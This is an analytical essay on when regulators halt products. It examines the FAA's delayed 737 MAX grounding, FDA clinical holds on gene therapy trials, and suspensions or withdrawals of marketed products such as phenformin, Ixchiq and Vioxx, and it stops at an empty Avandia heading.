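Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day. Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries followed by 12 March, and airlines elsewhere voluntarily stopped flying it.

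The FAA did not initially ground the aircraft. On 11 March it told other regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. At 6:10 the following evening, acting administrator Elwell said that the agency's review "shows no systemic performance issues" and that no foreign regulator had provided data that would justify a grounding.

Wallace's CNN report on the inspector general's findings says that engineers in the FAA's Seattle office overseeing Boeing recommended grounding the MAX while the investigation continued, because the crashes looked alike. Other data suggested that the crashes did not involve the same system, and senior officials chose to wait for more detailed information. The Independent reports that one engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers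 to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* gives this risk as a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days.

Nobody had reviewed that estimate, so officials had some reason to hesitate. But the earlier forecast implied a chance of about 0.7 percent for the whole world fleet over the same 60 days. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 30, which suggests that the FAA's view of the risk had never been based on much experience.

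Journalists describe the decision to wait differently. Wallace writes that the FAA initially overrode its engineers, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* objects that the agency was only waiting to obtain and interpret better data. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because the engineers wanted the aircraft grounded during the investigation. By deciding to wait, officials rejected that advice, at least temporarily.

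The better data came largely from Boeing. On the morning of 13 March, Bahrami joined an urgent call in which Boeing laid the flight traces from the two crashes over each other and explained how they matched. Boeing's investigator in Ethiopia also reported that the wreckage included a flap actuator, the device that moves the flaps, in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so this finding removed a good reason to doubt that MCAS had caused the crash, though it did not prove that it had.

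Bahrami told Elwell that they needed to ground the 737 MAX fleet, and the FAA announced the grounding at 3 p.m., before it had the contents of the flight recorders. Boeing itself recommended suspending flights worldwide, though it said it still had confidence in the aircraft, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*.

### Waiting for data or acting on resemblance

Elwell defended the delay, telling reporters that the FAA had been "resolute that we would not take action until we had data". Two months later, in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA credited its "data-driven approach" with giving the United States the safest air transport system in the world.

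There is a serious argument for waiting for firmer evidence before grounding an aircraft type. Accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so two crashes within minutes of take-off may have nothing else in common. Early satellite data can mislead until analysts refine them. If a regulator grounds aircraft after every coincidence, airlines may take its orders less seriously.

However, the FAA already knew about the faulty sensor and MCAS in March 2019, so it was not comparing two unexplained crashes. Every MAX still had the old software. Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but in later written answers he described the sensor failure and the role of MCAS. Linking a crash to a known, uncorrected fault should take much less evidence than discovering a new fault.

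A rough calculation shows how likely MCAS was to have caused the second crash, before anyone had studied that flight. The FAA's forecast implied about a 1.2 percent chance of another MCAS crash between October and March. Suppose the chance of an unrelated fatal MAX crash in the same months was between 2 and 5 percent. Given a crash, the probability that MCAS caused it would be between 1.2 / (1.2 + 5) and 1.2 / (1.2 + 2), or roughly 20 to 40 percent. If one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, the range would be about 70 to 85 percent. The FAA's optimism about pilots therefore made a coincidence seem more likely, even though the second crash was itself a reason to doubt that optimism.

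The three-day delay probably put few lives at risk. If the engineer's 25 percent applied to the world fleet, the chance of a crash in any three days was about 1.4 percent. American aircraft made up less than a fifth of that fleet, so their share was about 0.3 percent. Waiting adds little risk when the data arrive within days, but Elwell's rule had no deadline. If Boeing's investigator had needed three weeks to find the actuator, the risk would have been about seven times as great. The FAA also depended on Boeing for the evidence, and Boeing had an obvious interest in the outcome, although it supplied the evidence promptly in this instance.

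The decision not to ground the fleet after the Lion Air crash mattered far more than the delay in March, because it left the aircraft flying for more than four months. The FAA had enough data about the cause of the crash but too little about whether pilots could cope with it.

Regulators who act on resemblance alone risk grounding safe aircraft. These six cases cannot show how often that would happen, because they include only the halts that took place, and nobody keeps a list of the coincidences that regulators rightly ignored. The DC-10 and 737-9 cases also suggest that even a well-founded halt may cover many aircraft without the defect. EASA's reasoning in 2019 also didn't specify how similar two accidents must be. A new model that crashes twice in five months is an easy case, but an older type with thousands of aircraft will sometimes have two unrelated accidents close together.

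The FAA's other groundings do not quite fit either "wait for data" or "act on resemblance". The agency knew that the 787's batteries had overheated, the 737-9's door plug had come off and the MD-11's pylon had broken, but it did not know why, and it had no interim safeguard that it trusted. After the Lion Air crash it also knew what had failed, but it trusted pilots to contain the failure. A more useful test might be whether anyone has shown that the safeguard works. The FAA could have checked this in November 2018, without waiting for another crash, by putting ordinary airline crews in simulators and counting how many recovered.

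The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday. The inspector general also found that the agency's response to the two crashes followed its existing process, which relied heavily on engineers' judgement. In March 2019 the engineers judged that the aircraft should stop flying and their superiors did not, and the process apparently included no clear way to resolve the disagreement.

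## Clinical holds on drug trials

The FDA can delay or stop a drug trial with a clinical hold, an order that a mid-level official can give by telephone. It imposes several hundred a year. The FDA first reviews most drugs when few people have taken them and they cannot yet be legally sold, whereas the FAA has to decide whether to ground aircraft that are already carrying passengers.

### The 30-day default

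A company or university that wants to test a new drug on people needs an exemption from the ban on unapproved drugs. This organisation, called the trial's sponsor, sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains results from animal studies, details of how the drug is made and a plan for the trial. According to the federal regulations in the eCFR, the IND takes effect and the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA imposes a hold.

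The default spares sponsors an open-ended wait, but it gives reviewers little time. Once a trial is running, sponsors can change its direction or scope without telling the FDA in advance. When the FDA wrote the rules in 1987, it gave the short review time and the lack of notice as reasons for keeping holds informal. One commenter had asked for 48 hours' notice of any safety hold. Another wanted holds on other grounds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a hearing. The FDA rejected both requests in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

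### Grounds and procedure

A full hold covers every trial under an investigational new drug application (IND), while a partial hold covers only some of them or part of one. When the FDA puts a hold on an ongoing trial, no new participants may receive the drug. Those already taking it should stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

The grounds depend on the stage of testing. Phase 1 trials are small and mainly test safety. The FDA can hold one for any of these reasons:

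- Participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators are not qualified to run the trial.
- The brochure that informs investigators about the drug is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
- The IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The trial is for a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

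The same grounds apply to Phase 2 and 3 trials, which test whether the drug works. The FDA can also hold them if their plan is "clearly deficient in design" to meet its objectives, since such a trial would expose people to risk without producing useful results. In 1987 the agency deliberately left this ground out of the rules for Phase 1 trials to avoid impeding innovation, and accepted that a few badly designed early trials would go ahead.

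Because the risk must be "unreasonable", reviewers can weigh it against the disease. A chance of liver damage that would rule out a headache remedy might be acceptable in a treatment for a fatal condition. Insufficient information is a broader ground, because the FDA can use it without believing that the drug is dangerous. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples such as impurities that the sponsor has not described well enough, or a plan to dose everyone at once with a drug that might cause a sudden reaction.

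Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, the director of the division reviewing the IND, or someone acting for the director, orders the hold and briefly explains why. The FDA must then give the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days, up from the 15 it originally proposed.

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, but it has no equivalent of the NTSB to appeal to. Lawsuits are rare. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) describes one that the biotechnology company Regenxbio filed in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, complaining that the FDA had given no reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later.

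The FDA can also terminate an IND, which ends every trial under it and requires the sponsor to recall or dispose of unused supplies. The agency must normally propose the termination first, give the sponsor 30 days to reply and offer a hearing. If a trial presents "an immediate and substantial danger" to people's health, the head of one of the FDA's two drug centres can terminate the IND at once and offer the hearing afterwards. The agency generally tries a hold before termination.

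Companies often pause a trial before the FDA orders them to. They can end their own pause whenever they like, but once the FDA imposes a hold, only the agency can lift it. In August 2026 Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb paused trials of CAR-T therapies, which use engineered immune cells, against autoimmune diseases because of side effects (Wu 2026, *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns*). Gilead's pause of two CAR-T trials in lymphoma later became a partial hold (Gibney 2026, *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials*). So did MacroGenics' pause of enrolment in a trial for gynaecological cancers, which followed serious safety events in four patients, including a death. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reports that women already in the trial could keep taking the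 drug.

### How often the FDA imposes holds

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) received 1,410 new investigational new drug applications (INDs) and placed 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold in the first 30 days. The most common reasons concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacture, followed by the design or safety of the trial and then by animal toxicology. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year. Hold rates were similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers.

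Some kinds of product, such as plant-based drugs, do worse. A hold or a withdrawal was the first outcome for about a quarter of the plant-based drug INDs that the FDA received up to 2020, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*.

Counts that include trials already under way are higher. CDER imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, up from 198 in 2012. Of the 380, 259 were full and 121 were partial. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* lists 15,124 INDs for 2025, so there was roughly one hold in 2022 for every 40 applications active in 2025. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), which handles gene therapies, imposed 115 holds in 2022. Of these, 70 were on cell and gene therapies, down from 147 in 2018.

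A CBER official attributed the fall to earlier contact with sponsors, new procedures and staff training, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). Inside Health Policy reports that a study by current and former FDA officials also credits a pilot programme in 2023 and 2024.

Holds on individual products mostly become public when sponsors disclose them, so known examples are a poor guide to how long a typical hold lasts. Pink Sheet's examples include a two-month hold in 2018 on Sarepta's muscular dystrophy treatment Elevidys, a three-month hold on Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab, and a year-long hold on a bluebird bio treatment for sickle cell disease. The FDA lifted all three holds, so these examples leave out sponsors that gave up.

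Critics say the FDA uses holds too freely. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, said the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day and that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds. In 2023 two leading members of a House health subcommittee complained that CBER was holding trials over problems it could have resolved by talking to sponsors. Peter Marks, then CBER's director, pointed to inexperienced sponsors, missing information and his staff's workload.

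Under the 30-day default, a reviewer with an unanswered question on day 29 can either let the trial start or hold it, and holding it is safer for the reviewer. Some holds may therefore reflect a shortage of time more than a dangerous drug, which makes the annual number of holds a poor measure of danger.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the trials at Penn

Gene therapy usually uses a vector, a modified virus that carries a working gene into a patient's cells. Many therapies use the same vector or closely related ones, so when a patient is seriously injured in one trial, regulators have to decide which other trials to stop.

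Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and medicine kept it under control. He joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania to help babies with the severe form, according to Huxiu's *基因治疗，与18岁少年之死* (2026), a Chinese account of the case. On 13 September 1999, as the trial's 18th participant, he received a high dose of an adenovirus vector through the artery to his liver. The virus triggered a severe immune reaction, and he died four days later.

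Huxiu lists several breaches of the trial's rules. Gelsinger's ammonia level before treatment was high enough to exclude him. The researchers should have paused the trial after earlier participants suffered serious toxicity, and they had not told participants that monkeys had died at high doses.

In January 2000 the FDA halted all the gene therapy trials at the Penn institute that had run the study. The trials' medical risks varied, but they all depended on the same institution to follow its protocols and report harm. The FDA set out a similar approach in a 2002 draft guidance, *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct*, which covers holds on a study or site after serious violations or false reports.

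The case also exposed how little the FDA had been told. By Huxiu's count, 691 volunteers in American gene therapy trials had died or fallen seriously ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and researchers had reported only 39 of those cases promptly. The FDA can impose a hold quickly, by telephone, but it relies on others to report that a patient has been harmed.

### The leukaemia cases of 2002 and 2003

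The next class-wide halt followed a gene therapy trial in Paris. Doctors had taken blood stem cells from children born without a functioning immune system, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells. Most of the children developed working immune systems, but in 2002 one developed a leukaemia-like disease. The FDA then put on hold the few American trials that closely resembled the French one.

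In January 2003, after a second child fell ill, the FDA placed clinical holds on about 27 trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, including trials for other diseases. It did this even though it knew of no similar illness among their participants.

There were only two cases, but doctors had a good idea of how the treatment could cause leukaemia. A retrovirus inserts its genetic material into a cell's chromosomes, and in both children it had landed near a gene that can promote leukaemia. Any trial that used such a virus in the same kind of cell might have the same problem. The first case could have been exceptionally bad luck, but the second made that much less plausible.

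### Sarepta and Elevidys

By 2025 the FDA had approved Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, so the agency had to deal with one suspected hazard in both trials and ordinary medical use. Three patients had died of acute liver failure after receiving the company's gene therapies, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). Two were boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who could no longer walk and had received Elevidys. The third was an adult in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy.

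Sarepta had reported the third death to the FDA but left it out of a public announcement on 16 July. The press revealed the death the next day. Sarepta's chief executive, Douglas Ingram, told investors that the death was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand", according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*.

On Friday 18 July the FDA placed a clinical hold on Sarepta's limb-girdle trials, citing "unreasonable and significant risk". It also revoked a designation that could have sped up its review of other Sarepta therapies using the same vector, AAVrh74. But it only asked Sarepta to voluntarily stop shipping Elevidys.

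Sarepta at first refused the FDA's request to stop shipping its gene therapy Elevidys, saying it saw no new safety signals in patients who could walk (Fierce Pharma, *Sarepta stands behind Elevidys after FDA requests gene therapy be pulled*). On Monday evening it agreed to suspend US shipments, citing the need for a good working relationship with the FDA (BioSpace, *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*).

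The binding order made little immediate difference to the trials it covered. According to Global Genes, two days before the hold Sarepta had paused all its limb-girdle programmes except one that had finished treating patients. Sarepta kept shipping the product that patients were still receiving until the company agreed to stop.

The FDA then investigated the case of an eight-year-old boy who had died on 7 June after receiving Elevidys. It concluded that the treatment had not caused his death, and on 28 July it recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November it limited the drug's approval to those patients.

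### Regenxbio's two holds in 2026

On 28 January 2026 Regenxbio (2026) announced that the FDA had placed holds on two gene therapies, RGX-111 and RGX-121, for rare childhood diseases that damage the brain. A routine scan had found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had received RGX-111 four years earlier. The FDA also held RGX-121 because the products and patients were similar and the trials had a "shared risk". The agency was less than two weeks from deciding whether to approve RGX-121, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling*.

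Regenxbio objected that these were separate therapies and that none of the 32 patients treated with RGX-121 had a known tumour. That record offers limited reassurance, because if the true risk were one in 50, there would still be about a 52 percent chance of seeing no tumours in 32 patients. Some had also been treated recently, and a tumour might take years to appear. The record is evidence against a risk as high as one in ten, the rate among the ten patients treated with RGX-111, since the chance of seeing no tumours in 32 patients would then be only about 3 percent.

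The FDA also had evidence of how the treatment might have caused the tumour. Preliminary tests on the tumour found that genetic material from the vector had been inserted into the child's DNA, and that a gene linked to cancer was overactive. This resembled the French leukaemias, although investigators had not established that the treatment caused the tumour.

The FDA rejected RGX-121 in February and asked for more evidence. It dropped that demand after an appeal, according to Global Genes, and Regenxbio planned to reapply in the third quarter. The FDA placed a second hold on RGX-121 in August. After the January hold, Regenxbio had expanded its scans to include the spine, and the expanded scans had found small nodules or cysts in five patients, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Places RGX-121 Gene Therapy for MPS II on Clinical Hold* (2026).

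The patients had no symptoms, and radiologists thought the growths were probably benign. Nobody knows how common such growths are in untreated boys with the disease, because doctors do not routinely scan their spines. The extra monitoring was sensible, but without a comparison group it could not show whether the treatment had caused the growths. Scans of untreated boys would help, but the disease is so rare that researchers may struggle to find enough boys to scan.

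### Deciding that a harm belongs to a class

The rules contain no test for when a harm in one trial counts against another. Reviewers have to decide whether each trial exposes its own participants to an unreasonable risk, using injuries in other trials as evidence. The shared feature that links the trials has varied considerably from case to case.

| Halt | What happened | What the trials shared | Reach |
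|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, 2000 | One death and breaches of protocol | The institution | All the institute's gene therapy trials |
| Retroviral vectors, 2003 | Two leukaemias in France | Type of vector and type of cell | About 27 American trials |
| Sarepta, 2025 | Three deaths from liver failure | The AAVrh74 vector | Limb-girdle trials, plus a request about Elevidys |
| Regenxbio, January 2026 | One brain tumour | Similar products, patients and risks | Two therapies |

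A shared feature matters most when it could plausibly have caused the harm. Sarepta argued that its therapies treated different diseases, used different doses and were manufactured differently. But they used the same vector, and immune reactions to the vector are a leading suspected cause of liver damage from gene therapy, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request*. Sarepta's best argument was the difference in doses, since a smaller dose might provoke a weaker reaction. The difference in diseases did little to address the concern about the vector.

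Companies sometimes stop one of their own trials because of a death in another. In September 2025 the first patient in a trial of a Capsida Biotherapeutics gene therapy, a girl under four, died about 65 hours after receiving it. According to Huxiu's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), the company had engineered the outer shell, or capsid, of the virus carrying the therapy to enter the brain by attaching to cells lining its blood vessels, and the autopsy found damage to vessel linings. Capsida closed that trial and a Parkinson's disease trial that used the same capsid but had not yet treated anyone.

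Animal tests had not revealed the danger, even though monkeys had received up to about twice the girl's dose. Researchers had examined those monkeys months after treatment. They later repeated the experiment with a higher dose and different preventive drugs, and examined the brains after three days. They found swelling, and one monkey died. Because several conditions had changed, the new experiment cannot show which of them had kept the earlier tests from detecting the danger.

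### Why a hold is easier than a withdrawal

A trial usually involves few patients, and the sponsor knows who they are and which doctors have the drug. Stopping the trial therefore does not require notifying every pharmacy and prescriber. The sponsor loses time and money but has no sales to lose.

Uncertainty about whether the drug works also reduces the expected harm of a mistaken halt. Suppose that leaving a dangerous drug in use would do 50 units of harm, and that stopping a safe and effective one would do the same. By the earlier formula, the FDA should stop the drug once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 50 percent. If the drug is still in trials and has only a one in five chance of working, the expected harm of stopping it if it is safe falls to 10 units, and the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

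The burden of proof also differs. Missing information counts against a trial's sponsor, whereas the agency generally has to make its own case and offer a hearing to withdraw an approved drug against its maker's wishes.

These advantages shrink when a trial is a patient's best hope of treatment. Regenxbio's chief executive, Curran Simpson, warned that delay meant "continued neurodevelopmental decline in boys" with Hunter syndrome, the disease that RGX-121 treats. Simpson had a commercial interest in saying so, but the disease does cause this decline, and no later approval can reverse all of it. A gene therapy given once also cannot be stopped, so a hold protects only the trial patients who have not yet received it, and the others depend on continued monitoring.

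## Removing drugs, devices and food already on sale

Once a drug is on sale, a mid-level FDA official can no longer stop it with a telephone call. Only the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately, and secretaries have apparently done so only once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin. The FDA also has no general power to order drug recalls, though Congress has let it order recalls of medical devices, food, controlled substances (drugs such as opioids that people may abuse) and biologics (products such as vaccines and blood that come from living material). The FDA rarely uses these powers because companies usually remove a dangerous product first.

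### The powers, product by product

A suspension makes new shipments unlawful, while a recall brings back stock that shops, hospitals or patients already have.

| Product | What the government can order | Required finding |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Suspension of approval, by the health secretary | Imminent hazard to public health |
| Biologics | Suspension of the licence | Reasonable grounds to believe that there is a ground for revoking it, and a resulting danger to health |
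| Biologics | Recall of a batch | Imminent or substantial hazard to public health |
| Devices | A stop to distribution and use, then a recall | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Controlled substances (since 2018) | A stop to distribution, then a recall | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Food (since 2011) | Recall | Reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or breaks allergen labelling rules, and that it will cause serious harm or death |

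For devices, the FDA first orders the company to stop distribution and tell users to stop using the product. The company can then have a hearing within 10 days. The FDA can extend the order to a recall only after that, so the company can contest the order before it has to do the expensive work of collecting the devices.

The gap for ordinary drugs came up in a lawsuit over the abortion drug mifepristone. In February 2026 a federal judge told the government to explain whether the FDA could act immediately if it discovered a problem while reviewing the drug's safety. The FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) says that, apart from the secretary's power to suspend, the agency could issue no "interim orders".

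The FDA can require a new warning on a drug's label, but a company that objects can draw the process out to 90 days, even without an appeal. The company has 30 days to respond, talks can last another 30, the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 more to submit the new label. Changing the rules on who may prescribe or dispense a drug can take longer, with up to 120 days for the company's proposal and 180 for the FDA's decision, although the agency can move faster if it needs to.

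### Phenformin, 1977

Phenformin controlled blood sugar in adults with diabetes, but it could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. It was still on sale in April 1977, when a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned the health secretary to suspend it.

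The FDA held a public hearing on the petition in May and separately began ordinary withdrawal proceedings, with hearings due to start in October. On 25 July the secretary, Joseph Califano, suspended phenformin's approvals and gave the manufacturers 90 days to end general sales. The order came 94 days after the petition, so ending general sales took about six months, even though the government used its fastest power over drugs.

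FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between four and 60 patients a month and that ordinary proceedings would take another six to 12 months. Califano did not need a more precise estimate of the deaths, because most patients could switch to other treatments, and the 90 days gave them time to do so. At the estimated rates, 12 to 180 patients would have died during that period if use had continued unchanged. Califano also arranged a limited supply for the few patients whose need for phenformin justified the risk.

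Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug on sale. They argued that the hazard could not be imminent because much of the evidence had long been available. In *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. He held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm could be expected before the ordinary proceedings could finish, even if there was no crisis. This test makes an emergency order easier to justify when the ordinary process is slower.

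Corcoran noted that no secretary had used the power before. His reading made it fairly easy to use again, but phenformin also became a benchmark of risk that other drugs had to reach. In the 1980s, Secretary Margaret Heckler refused to declare the painkiller phenylbutazone an imminent hazard. Pink Sheet reported that the drug's risk of death from two blood disorders was in the range that the phenformin decision had treated as acceptable.

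### The Ixchiq vaccine, 2025

The FDA has a separate power to suspend biologics, which it can use without the secretary. It did so in August 2025 with Ixchiq, a vaccine containing a live, weakened form of the chikungunya virus. Mosquitoes spread the virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain. The FDA had approved Ixchiq in 2023 because it produced antibodies, and no trial had yet shown that it prevented the disease.

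In spring 2025, reports accumulated that older people had fallen seriously ill after vaccination, with symptoms like those of chikungunya. On 9 May the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of the vaccine in people aged 60 and over. A week later the FDA began changing the label. It approved the new warnings and lifted the pause 82 days after that, on 6 August (FDA, 2025).

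The agency suspended the licence only 16 days later. Vinayak Prasad, who headed the FDA's biologics centre, gave his reasons in a memorandum, *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*. A new search of the reporting database on 15 August had found four more serious cases, bringing the total to 32, with 21 people hospitalised and three deaths. Tests had found the vaccine strain of the virus in five patients, including one who died, so the vaccine had almost certainly made them ill. Prasad put most weight on a new case in a 55-year-old man with symptoms of meningitis or encephalitis, which he saw as further evidence that the danger was not limited to the elderly.

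On 21 August the FDA asked the manufacturer, Valneva, whether it would voluntarily stop distribution, and Valneva did not indicate that it would. The FDA telephoned the next day to suspend the licence, effective at 1:35 p.m. In its confirming letter, the FDA (2025) warned of criminal penalties for further shipments and required Valneva to notify every distributor that had received the vaccine in the previous 60 days. Valneva replied that the four new cases resembled earlier ones, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*.

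The four cases did not change the assessment much, so the decision depended on whether the vaccine's benefits had outweighed its risks from the start. FDA analysts had compared the hospital stays it would prevent with the serious adverse events it would cause, assuming an outbreak like the one on La Réunion in 2025 and a vaccine that was 97 percent effective. For a six-month trip, they calculated that 100,000 doses would prevent 41 hospital stays and cause 485 serious adverse events among travellers under 65. Among older travellers, the same number of doses would prevent 220 hospital stays and cause 250 serious adverse events.

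Those estimates of harm are much higher than the rates in the reports Prasad cited, about 21 serious events per 100,000 doses in younger adults and 136 in older ones. At the reported rates, the vaccine would do more good than harm for both groups on a six-month trip, but not on a trip of four weeks or less. Prasad rightly says that such reports usually understate the true rate. If doctors had reported only half of the serious events, the benefit would disappear for both groups even on the longer trip. The benefit would also shrink if the vaccine were less than 97 percent effective. The suspension was defensible on this evidence, but the case for it was weaker than the analysts' figures suggest.

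The suspension's timing gave critics another reason for doubt. It came amid a wider shift in federal vaccine policy, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, observes in *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) that the FDA had rarely suspended products and had not previously done so while proposing to withdraw them. Without a suspension, a company can keep selling its product until the withdrawal proceedings end.

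The decision never went to a hearing. Valneva was still waiting for a reply to its formal response in January 2026, when the FDA put a clinical hold on further trials because of a newly reported case abroad. Valneva then gave up both the licence application and its permission to run American trials (Valneva, 2026). The halt also ended Valneva's obligation to run studies that could have shown whether the halt was right, because the FDA dropped that requirement when it revoked the licence at the company's request. According to the FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026), one of these studies was a randomised trial that would have vaccinated at least 10,000 people and looked for severe reactions.

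### Why companies usually act first

The food recall law requires the FDA to give a company the chance to act voluntarily before ordering a recall. Lawyers call the formal notice a "last chance letter", according to Food Law Blog (2018). The FDA did not have to order a recall in the first seven years after Congress gave it the power to do so.

The FDA issued its first mandatory recall order on 2 April 2018, against Triangle Pharmanaturals, which sold powdered kratom, a plant that some people take as a stimulant or painkiller. Several of the company's products had tested positive for salmonella. Triangle had failed to respond to the FDA's request for a voluntary recall, as Kaur and Ellison (2018) explain in *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*. The order covered all food containing powdered kratom that the company had made, processed, packed or held, not only the products that had tested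 positive.

Triangle gained little by holding out. A company that expects to lose its product can choose the timing and wording of the announcement if it acts first. If it waits for an order, customers and the lawyers of anyone the product has injured will know that it had to be forced. Morgan Lewis makes a similar point about suspensions, which give the FDA considerable leverage in negotiations because they can leave a company scrambling to regain its market and reassure investors.

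The small number of orders is therefore poor evidence that the powers are useless, since their main effect may be on companies that never receive an order. But this explanation is weaker for ordinary drugs, because the FDA cannot threaten a recall order and only a cabinet member can suspend an approval. Drug companies still tend to comply, as Sarepta eventually did with Elevidys, probably because they fear lawsuits and need the FDA's goodwill for their other products. A company that is confident in its drug, perhaps wrongly, and earning a lot from it has more reason to delay.

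### How long withdrawals take

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013. They searched the medical literature for the first report of the harm that led to each withdrawal. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal anywhere in the world was six years, and for a quarter of the medicines the gap was at least 15 years.

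The median delay was only three years for drugs launched after 1960. This improvement may be partly an illusion, because a study that ended in 2013 could not record a 20-year delay for a drug launched in 2000. Onakpoya and colleagues found that, over the decades, harms were detected sooner after launch, but the time from the first report to withdrawal did not consistently shrink.

These figures understate the delay for many patients because they only count the time until the first country acted. Of the 462 medicines, 179 left the market in only one country and 43 left it worldwide. However, the study includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so each first report looks like a warning in hindsight. Doctors also publish many suspicions that come to nothing, and a regulator cannot tell at the time which ones are correct.

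### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in May 1999. Merck promoted it as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers and tested this in a trial called VIGOR, with 8,076 rheumatoid arthritis patients. Half took a high dose of Vioxx and half took naproxen, an older drug. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems. But 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*.

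The FDA received these results in June 2000. The percentages imply about 20 heart attacks against four. If the two drugs were equally risky, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in 500 trials. The difference was almost certainly real, but nobody could tell which drug had caused it, because no patients had taken a placebo. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that VIGOR's investigators suggested naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. That could explain the whole difference only if naproxen prevented about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

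In April 2002, 22 months after receiving the results, the FDA added information about heart risks to the label. David Graham, a drug safety specialist at the agency, later told the Senate that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe showed that the risk of heart attack and stroke doubled in patients who took it for more than 18 months. According to News On 6, Merck's president said the company had acted within four days of learning the result.

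Graham is also the source of the best-known estimates of the harm. His study, using the records of the health provider Kaiser Permanente, implied nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. That estimate was probably too low, because the study compared Vioxx with Celebrex, a similar drug that may share some of its risk. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) preferred a range of 88,000 to 139,000, based on the risks in Merck's trials, and thought 30 to 40 percent of these patients had died.

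Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) give a much larger figure in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. They multiply the excess risk in APPROVe by the 80 million people who took Vioxx worldwide and get a potential 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That is almost certainly too high, since many people took the drug for only a few weeks, much less time than the patients in APPROVe.

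Vioxx was on sale for about 64 months, and the FDA had the VIGOR results for 51 of them. If the harm was spread evenly, between 70,000 and 110,000 of the cases in Graham's range came after this first strong warning. Withdrawing the drug in June 2000 would have been hard to justify from one trial with an ambiguous comparison. Graham thought the FDA should have banned the high dose, which would have prevented only some of these cases. The FDA could also have immediately required a placebo-controlled trial of heart risks, with a deadline for Merck to report the results.

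### Avandia

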